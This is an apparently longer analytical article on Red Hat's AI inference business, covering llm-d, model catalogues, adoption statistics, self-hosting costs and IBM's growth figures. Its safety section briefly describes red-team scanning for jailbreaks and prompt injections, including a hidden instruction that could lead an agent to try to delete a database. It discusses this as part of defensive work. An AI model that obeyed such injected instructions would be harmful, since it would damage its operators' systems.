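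The second technique separates reading the prompt from writing the answer. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. When both happen on the same machine, one user's long prompt can delay everyone else's answers. llm-d assigns the two jobs to separate groups of machines and passes the KV cache from one group to the other over a fast network. Operators can then expand whichever group is short of capacity.

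Version 1.0 of llm-d came out on 20 October 2026. In the release post, its maintainers wrote that "any model, any accelerator, any cloud" was "now something you can deploy" (llm-d, 2026). They reported that the software runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, and that it works with SGLang, a rival of vLLM. The hosting company DigitalOcean uses llm-d to serve Kimi K3 on both AMD and Nvidia hardware.

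The performance figures published around the release come mostly from earlier versions. Google Cloud built its own gateway on llm-d's routing component. The gateway doubled the share of input found in the cache from 35 to 70 percent and cut time to first token by more than 35 percent. Amazon's cloud division reported up to 70 percent more tokens per second than with standard vLLM. IBM Research and Red Hat ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 753 billion parameters, on 544 H100s. According to Hess, switching from approximate to exact cache-aware routing raised throughput by 79 percent and cut time to first token by 67 percent on one test for agents.

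These results come from companies that develop or sell the software, but each is a like-for-like comparison. The claims about cost are harder to interpret. Hess put GLM-5.2's cost per token at a fifth to a tenth of commercial prices, for highly repetitive traffic and at current chip rental rates. A company with less traffic would still pay for the chips when they sat idle. IBM's *llm-d 1.0 Advances Open, Cost-Efficient AI Inference for Production Scale* (2026) describes a research project that spent 11.5 times less on inference with open models and llm-d than it would have with proprietary models alone. Both the models and the serving software differ in that comparison, so llm-d may account for only part of the saving.

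Red Hat's supported products also don't yet fully deliver "any cloud." In version 3.5, Red Hat fully supported distributed inference on the Kubernetes services of Microsoft and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI hardware. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, it was a technology preview, an early release not meant for production.

### More models, including large ones

"Any model" has become a more accurate description over time. By 2024 Red Hat had gone from supplying no models to supplying only Granite. This suited InstructLab, because people who improve a model together need to start from the same one. Inference software doesn't require a shared model, and in 2025 Red Hat began to offer models from other developers after validating them. Version 3.5 added more than 20, including Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Validated models come with tested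 settings and commands for running them, and Red Hat checks how reliably they call other software, which agents must do constantly. Customers can load other models, but then have to do more of this work themselves.

The new emphasis also makes Red Hat less dependent on its forecast that small models will be good enough. Paging, compression and routing help large open models at least as much as small ones. When Kurtić and colleagues sent requests one at a time, 4-bit weights cut the cost per query by a factor of two to three for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, and five to seven for the 405-billion-parameter model, which needed four accelerators instead of 16. Large models also lose less accuracy when compressed. Red Hat Developer reports that recent 4-bit models with 70 to 235 billion parameters keep about 99 percent of their original score, compared with 95 to 98 percent for those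 with 7 to 14 billion.

Customers will run small models on vLLM if those are sufficient, and will have even more use for llm-d if they need GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Red Hat still depends on good open-weight models and on customers with enough work to justify the hardware, which for GLM-5.2 can mean hundreds of H100s rather than the laptop that Hicks talked about in 2024.

Version 3.4 added support for speculative decoding, in which a small model typically predicts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. SiliconANGLE reported that Red Hat expects this to make responses two to three times faster.

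### What a company takes on when it hosts models

When a company uses a closed model over a network, the provider does much of the work of running it. If the company hosts a model itself, its staff must decide who may use the model, track the cost and test whether the model is safe.

Rawls describes a company in which three teams each have their own keys to an outside model and nobody adds up the spending. In version 3.4, Red Hat addresses this with a model-as-a-service gateway. The IT department approves a set of models and offers them through this single gateway, where it controls access, records usage and applies the company's rules. In effect, it becomes an AI provider for its colleagues. Version 3.5 can put urgent requests ahead of background jobs when they share accelerators, and can try a new model on a fraction of the traffic before everyone gets it. It also counts tokens by user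 so finance staff can assign costs to departments, but Red Hat labels that feature a technology preview.

For safety testing, Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, a London company founded in 2011, in December 2025. Its software, AIMI, quantifies the risks in a model and its data, according to Red Hat. Version 3.4 combined Chatterbox's technology with Garak, an open source scanner that attacks a model with hostile prompts and records which ones succeed. Techzine reported that it looks for bias, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email).

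In version 3.5 the catalogue of validated models shows Garak scores for safety, toxic language and the exposure of personal data, so customers can compare models before choosing one. The scores apply to the model as Red Hat tested it. If the pump maker tunes that model on its support cases, the new version may reveal customers' details that the original never contained. Red Hat's EvalHub tool runs safety tests on models that customers have brought or changed, as well as on agents and retrieval systems. Red Hat says the tool can generate the certifications that regulators require. A good result shows only that the model withstood the attacks in the test, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

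Red Hat therefore adds checks while the model is running. NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, keeps conversations on permitted subjects and within the company's rules. Agents need stricter control because they can act on what they read. If a hidden instruction led an agent to try to delete a database, a check at the gateway could block the command. Red Hat advertised this protection in its press release for version 3.5, but its more detailed product post lists the gateway checks as a technology preview. Bram (2026) reported in *AI agent infrastructure* that by November 2026 Red Hat was also working with Nvidia to build OpenShell into its platform. OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment and limits which networks and passwords the agent can use, so a tricked agent can do less damage.

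## What analysts and adoption figures show

Industry analysts mostly approved of Red Hat's shift to inference. In *Red Hat Moves to Simplify Enterprise AI with Neural Magic Acquisition*, Ashley (2024) argued that companies were struggling to get generative AI projects past the trial stage and that more efficient inference would help. He thought vLLM could become a standard with Red Hat's backing. That forecast looks sound, since Google Cloud has since built a gateway on part of llm-d, which runs vLLM. Adoption doesn't guarantee sales, though, because Google can use the software without paying Red Hat. Ashley's employer, the research firm Futurum, discloses that it works or has worked for companies named in the article.

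Volk (2025) was a little more careful, writing in *Open Source LLMs for Everyone at Scale* that the purchase met a demand for better performance at lower cost and had "the potential" to set Red Hat apart from its competitors.

The market research firm Techaisle makes the fullest case for the strategy in *Red Hat's AI Platform Play*, published after the launch of Red Hat AI 3. Techaisle thinks companies are stuck between closed models that may lock them in and open models that are hard to run. It argues that Red Hat can become the "Linux of Enterprise AI" by supplying the inference layer. Developers can keep using OpenAI's request format while their employer moves the model onto its own machines, which Techaisle calls "attract and control".

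Techaisle also identifies integration work as the main practical weakness of supporting any hardware. Five kinds of accelerator, 20 models and four places to run them make 400 possible combinations, and someone has to make sure the chosen one works. Techaisle's remedy is a package Red Hat sells with Cisco, which solves the problem by combining Red Hat's software with Cisco's servers, networking and security products, but offers less choice. Techaisle also doubts that midsize companies will deploy the platform themselves, and expects them to buy finished products from firms that build on it.

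The enthusiasm of theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video arm, deserves less weight. In SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI* (2024), theCUBE analyst Rob Strechay said that customer service staff using InstructLab and RHEL AI would find answers quickly and "don't get hallucinations". No tuning method can guarantee that, and in IBM's later test on a storage manual, the best tuned model got 13 percent of the questions wrong even with retrieval. TheCUBE disclosed that it was a paid media partner of the conference where Strechay was speaking.

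### Open-weight models in business

Companies are using open-weight models much more than they did a year ago, but still spend little on them. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that closed models handled 87 percent of companies' AI workloads, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19 percent of use, up from 11 percent a year earlier, and 4 percent of spending.

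Open models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens because they are cheaper. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's findings, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19 percent share of tokens comes to about 4 percent of spending.

Data from gateways, services that pass an application's requests to many models, show faster growth. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models handled 11 percent of its tokens in April 2026 and 29 percent in June. The share reached 56 percent in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). At Databricks, a data platform company, the open-weight share rose from 7.3 percent in July to about 33 percent in September, then settled near 31 percent while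 OpenAI was cutting its prices (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). The timing suggests that some customers will return to a closed model if it becomes cheap enough.

A few heavy users can shift such figures greatly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market, and notes that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, counts companies rather than tokens. In July, 6.1 percent of the customers that spent money on AI paid for platforms serving open or Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune (2026).

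These companies are adding open models to closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 96.4 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. At Databricks, the share of companies using a single model supplier fell from 64 percent in July to 28 percent in early November, though a company that tried a second supplier even once no longer counted as using one. Both findings support Hicks's forecast that no single vendor would build AI.

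Large companies were less keen on open-weight models at the start of the year. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for the investment firm a16z and described "an emerging oligopoly". The Decoder reported that more than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models because those models improved faster, the companies lacked their own AI staff, and they worried about data security. Red Hat cites data security as a reason to choose open-weight models instead. Opinion may have shifted by November, since 58 percent of 259 executives told the consultancy Capgemini that they expected to use open-weight models more, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

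The best open models are now close to the best closed ones. NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report gives Kimi K3 a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against 61 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. On Databricks' own programming tasks, the open models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 succeeded 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched Opus 5.5's success rate at about a thirtieth of the cost per task, so customers don't need an open model to save money.

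Scores like these support Red Hat's case for open models more than its case for small ones, since Kimi K3 is one of the largest. The evidence for small models comes largely from people who sell products built on them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites the head of the software company DevRev, who says many customer service tasks need only a smaller model, and that open and frontier models are almost equally accurate on a benchmark DevRev designed. This is plausible for routine work, but DevRev's benchmark isn't an independent test. According to 观察者网, only 10 percent of AI developers tune existing models by training them further, up from 6 percent in 2025, and 91 percent of those rely on outside partners.

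### Dependence on Chinese laboratories

For American companies that want open-weight models, "any model" currently means mostly Chinese ones. 观察者网 reports that 89 percent of these companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese models, including 61 percent to Moonshot AI's Kimi. Meta's Llama, the most popular Western family, gets 7 percent.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China. If relations with China get worse, the company can keep using the weights it already has, but a government may restrict later versions. Some companies have clients or regulators who won't accept a Chinese model. Red Hat can offer these companies Google's Gemma 4 or Nvidia's Nemotron 3, but they will have fewer models to choose from.

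VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people at or advising organisations with at least 100 employees. Most of those whose organisations ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. An approved catalogue like Red Hat's would at least give them a record to check.

### Choice of accelerator and work with Nvidia

In China, Red Hat supports accelerators from the local maker MetaX as well as American ones, according to 李. 邹 (2026), in *红帽：以开放平台填平AI生产化鸿沟*, reports that one large customer, the insurer Taikang, uses Red Hat AI to manage different kinds of GPU together, and that this shortened deployment time for DeepSeek and Qwen models. Red Hat gave Taikang an award for the project, so it's probably one of the better examples.

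Red Hat is working more closely with Nvidia than the slogan suggests. Its AI Factory with Nvidia, which Red Hat describes as "co-engineered", combines Red Hat's platform with Nvidia's accelerators, networking and AI software. According to SiliconANGLE, Red Hat also announced support in May 2026 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and forthcoming Vera Rubin platform, along with containers that use Nvidia's hardware to encrypt data and models or otherwise protect them from other programs. A customer that adopts the whole package and later wants AMD's chips will also have to replace the networking and some of the software.

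Customers seem to want such packages. Kevin Kennedy, who manages Red Hat's sales partners, told CRN that "the customer doesn't want to piecemeal it anymore" and prefers a tested combination from one place. Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO*, quotes Kennedy on growing partnerships with Nvidia, Cisco and Dell. Techaisle makes the same point about integration. Red Hat can keep the software portable, but customers who buy a bundle for convenience may use that portability only to bargain when they renew their contracts.

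Companies are still interested in alternatives to Nvidia. When VentureBeat asked which new computing option they were most likely to evaluate, 26 percent chose accelerators from other makers and 24 percent chose Nvidia's newest GPUs, a negligible difference given the survey's small size. Nvidia is also expanding beyond chips. In September it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the website where most companies get their open models, according to Gillin.

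### Where companies run their models

Red Hat's strategy depends on companies running models themselves, and there is little sign yet that most of them plan to. VentureBeat asked 62 companies that were planning to adopt a new AI computing platform within a year which ones they were considering. Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud were each named by 31 percent, and OpenAI by 29 percent. Only 8 percent named a GPU cluster in their own or a shared data centre, and 5 percent named a self-managed open source system. The question covered new purchases, not the machines companies already have.

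*IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told financial analysts that concerns about sovereignty and data protection are producing a boom in AI infrastructure on companies' own premises. He also said 90 percent of business data is outside the cloud. If that's right, it supports Wright's argument that AI will follow the data, but companies may also move their data to the cloud or send only the few passages a model needs.

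The gateway figures don't show whether Red Hat benefits from the use of open models, because Vercel's and Databricks' customers get those models from a host. They can already switch models without installing anything, and the host manages the accelerators. Open-weight models could therefore win a large part of the market while Red Hat's platform gains little. Red Hat has responded by becoming a host too, and now sells access to open models by the token on IBM's cloud.

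### When self-hosting is cheaper

The cost argument depends on how busy a company can keep its accelerators. Suppose the pump maker rents a system that can process 100 billion tokens a month for $10,000. At full capacity, it pays $0.10 per million tokens. These figures are illustrative but realistic. Hess estimates that running GLM-5.2 costs a fifth to a tenth of commercial prices, which would be $0.07 to $0.14 based on the $0.70 average price of closed models.

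The company pays the same rent when the system is idle, so if it uses a fraction *u* of the capacity, each million tokens costs $0.10 / *u*. The table compares the company's monthly bill with what the same tokens would cost from outside providers at the average prices in Menlo's data.

| Capacity used | Tokens per month | Own system | Open model from a host | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 billion | $10,000 | $13,000 | $70,000 |
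| 77% | 77 billion | $10,000 | $10,000 | $54,000 |
| 50% | 50 billion | $10,000 | $6,500 | $35,000 |
| 14% | 14 billion | $10,000 | $1,800 | $10,000 |

Self-hosting costs the pump maker less than the closed model once it uses more than 14 percent of its system's capacity. To cost less than buying an open model from a host, the system must run above 77 percent of capacity around the clock. Few companies get near that. In VentureBeat's survey, 81 percent of those running AI in production said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time. At 50 percent of capacity, the pump maker would save $25,000 a month by replacing the closed model with its own system, but $28,500 by buying the open model from a host.

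Staff costs make the comparison less favorable to Red Hat. If the pump maker also spends $10,000 a month on an engineer to look after the system, it needs to use 29 percent of the system's capacity to spend less than it would on the closed model, and it can't undercut the host even at full capacity. A bank with 50 such systems could spread the cost of a few engineers over all of them. The averages also cover models with very different prices. A company that needs a large open model will pay a host more than $0.13, and one that can use GPT-6 Luna may pay much less than $0.70. The example assumes that all three options do the job equally well.

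Falling prices can help either side. 观察者网 reports that the average price of open models fell by a factor of 3.3. If it fell that much again, to about $0.04, a pump maker tied to its old rent would lose money even at full capacity. Better software, however, gets more tokens out of the same chips. The 79 percent increase in throughput that IBM and Red Hat measured with llm-d's exact routing would lower the 77 percent threshold to 43 percent. But llm-d is free, and hosts such as DigitalOcean use it too, so competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers.

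Cost alone is therefore a good reason to consider open models, though for most companies it is a fairly weak reason to host them. The case for hosting is stronger for companies with steady, heavy traffic. It is also stronger for those whose data must stay on site, and they may reasonably pay more for it.

### Two studies behind Red Hat's sales case

Red Hat advertises a 233 percent return on investment from Red Hat AI, a figure from a February 2026 study that it commissioned from Forrester Consulting. Return on investment is normally the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost, so every dollar spent would bring in $3.33. The customer in the study is a composite that Forrester based on companies already using Red Hat AI.

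Such a study can show which benefits satisfied customers believe they got and how these might add up. Because it covers only current customers, it leaves out companies that tried the product and gave up, so it can't show what a typical buyer should expect. A buyer also can't tell from the headline figure whether free vLLM or a hosted model would have done as well. Real companies rarely know their return this precisely. In VentureBeat's survey, only 10 percent had a figure for their AI infrastructure that their finance department had approved.

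The other study, a survey of 402 IT decision-makers in more than ten industries, concerns the problem Red Hat claims to solve. Red Hat and two Chinese organisations published it in October 2026. 邹 reports that 85 percent of the respondents' companies had begun an AI strategy or pilot, but fewer than 30 percent had reached production. According to the published explanation, the models are good enough, but companies get stuck on scheduling hardware, controlling agents, deploying models and calculating the value.

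The gap is believable, and Ashley described something similar in 2024. But "a strategy or pilot" is a low bar, and some pilots rightly stop because the idea was bad. Because the survey covered companies' progress at only one point in time, it can't establish that a common platform would have moved more of them into production. The explanation given for the gap also matches a list of Red Hat's products. Testing whether a common platform helps would require comparing similar companies with and without one.

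### What drives Red Hat's growth

Red Hat is growing faster than the rest of IBM. IBM (2026) reported that Red Hat's revenue grew 11 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, down from 13 percent growth in the first quarter but above the 5 percent for the whole company. Bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, grew by a percentage in the high teens, according to Kovar, which suggests that revenue growth may speed up again. IBM gives a single growth figure for all of Red Hat, so its results don't show how much of the growth comes from AI.

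LeMagIT's *Red Hat voit l'IA comme un cheval de Troie pour OpenShift* (2026) reported in November that Red Hat readily admits virtualization does more than AI to drive OpenShift's growth. Virtualization divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Many companies use VMware's software for this, and they have faced steep price rises since the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware in late 2023. Red Hat offers OpenShift as a replacement because it can run virtual machines beside containers.

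Techzine's *Red Hat OpenShift gaat taai virtualisatie-hoofdpijndossier te lijf* reported in June that OpenShift had passed $2 billion in annual recurring revenue and that its use for virtual machines had grown 400 percent. Mike Barrett, who runs Red Hat's hybrid platforms, told Techzine that customers are leaving VMware mainly because they can no longer justify the cost. Many have contracts of five to eight years, so some are only now facing the higher prices. In August, Millward found that these migrations were still driving Red Hat's growth.

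The experience of VMware's customers is some of the best evidence for Red Hat's warning about lock-in, though it has nothing to do with AI. They depended on one supplier, its new owner raised the price, and they are now paying for a difficult migration. Companies that rely on one AI provider could face the same problem. But most of VMware's customers acted only after the price increase, and AI prices have so far been falling.

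The migrations may also help Red Hat sell AI later, since a company that has moved its virtual machines to OpenShift already has the platform on which Red Hat's AI tools run. LeMagIT reports that Red Hat also uses AI as an argument for modernising old applications. Krishna similarly told analysts that companies must rewrite or update applications to get value from AI, and then need somewhere to run them. An application on OpenShift can call a closed model over the network as easily as an open one hosted alongside it, so Red Hat can profit from the spread of AI even among customers who never host a model.
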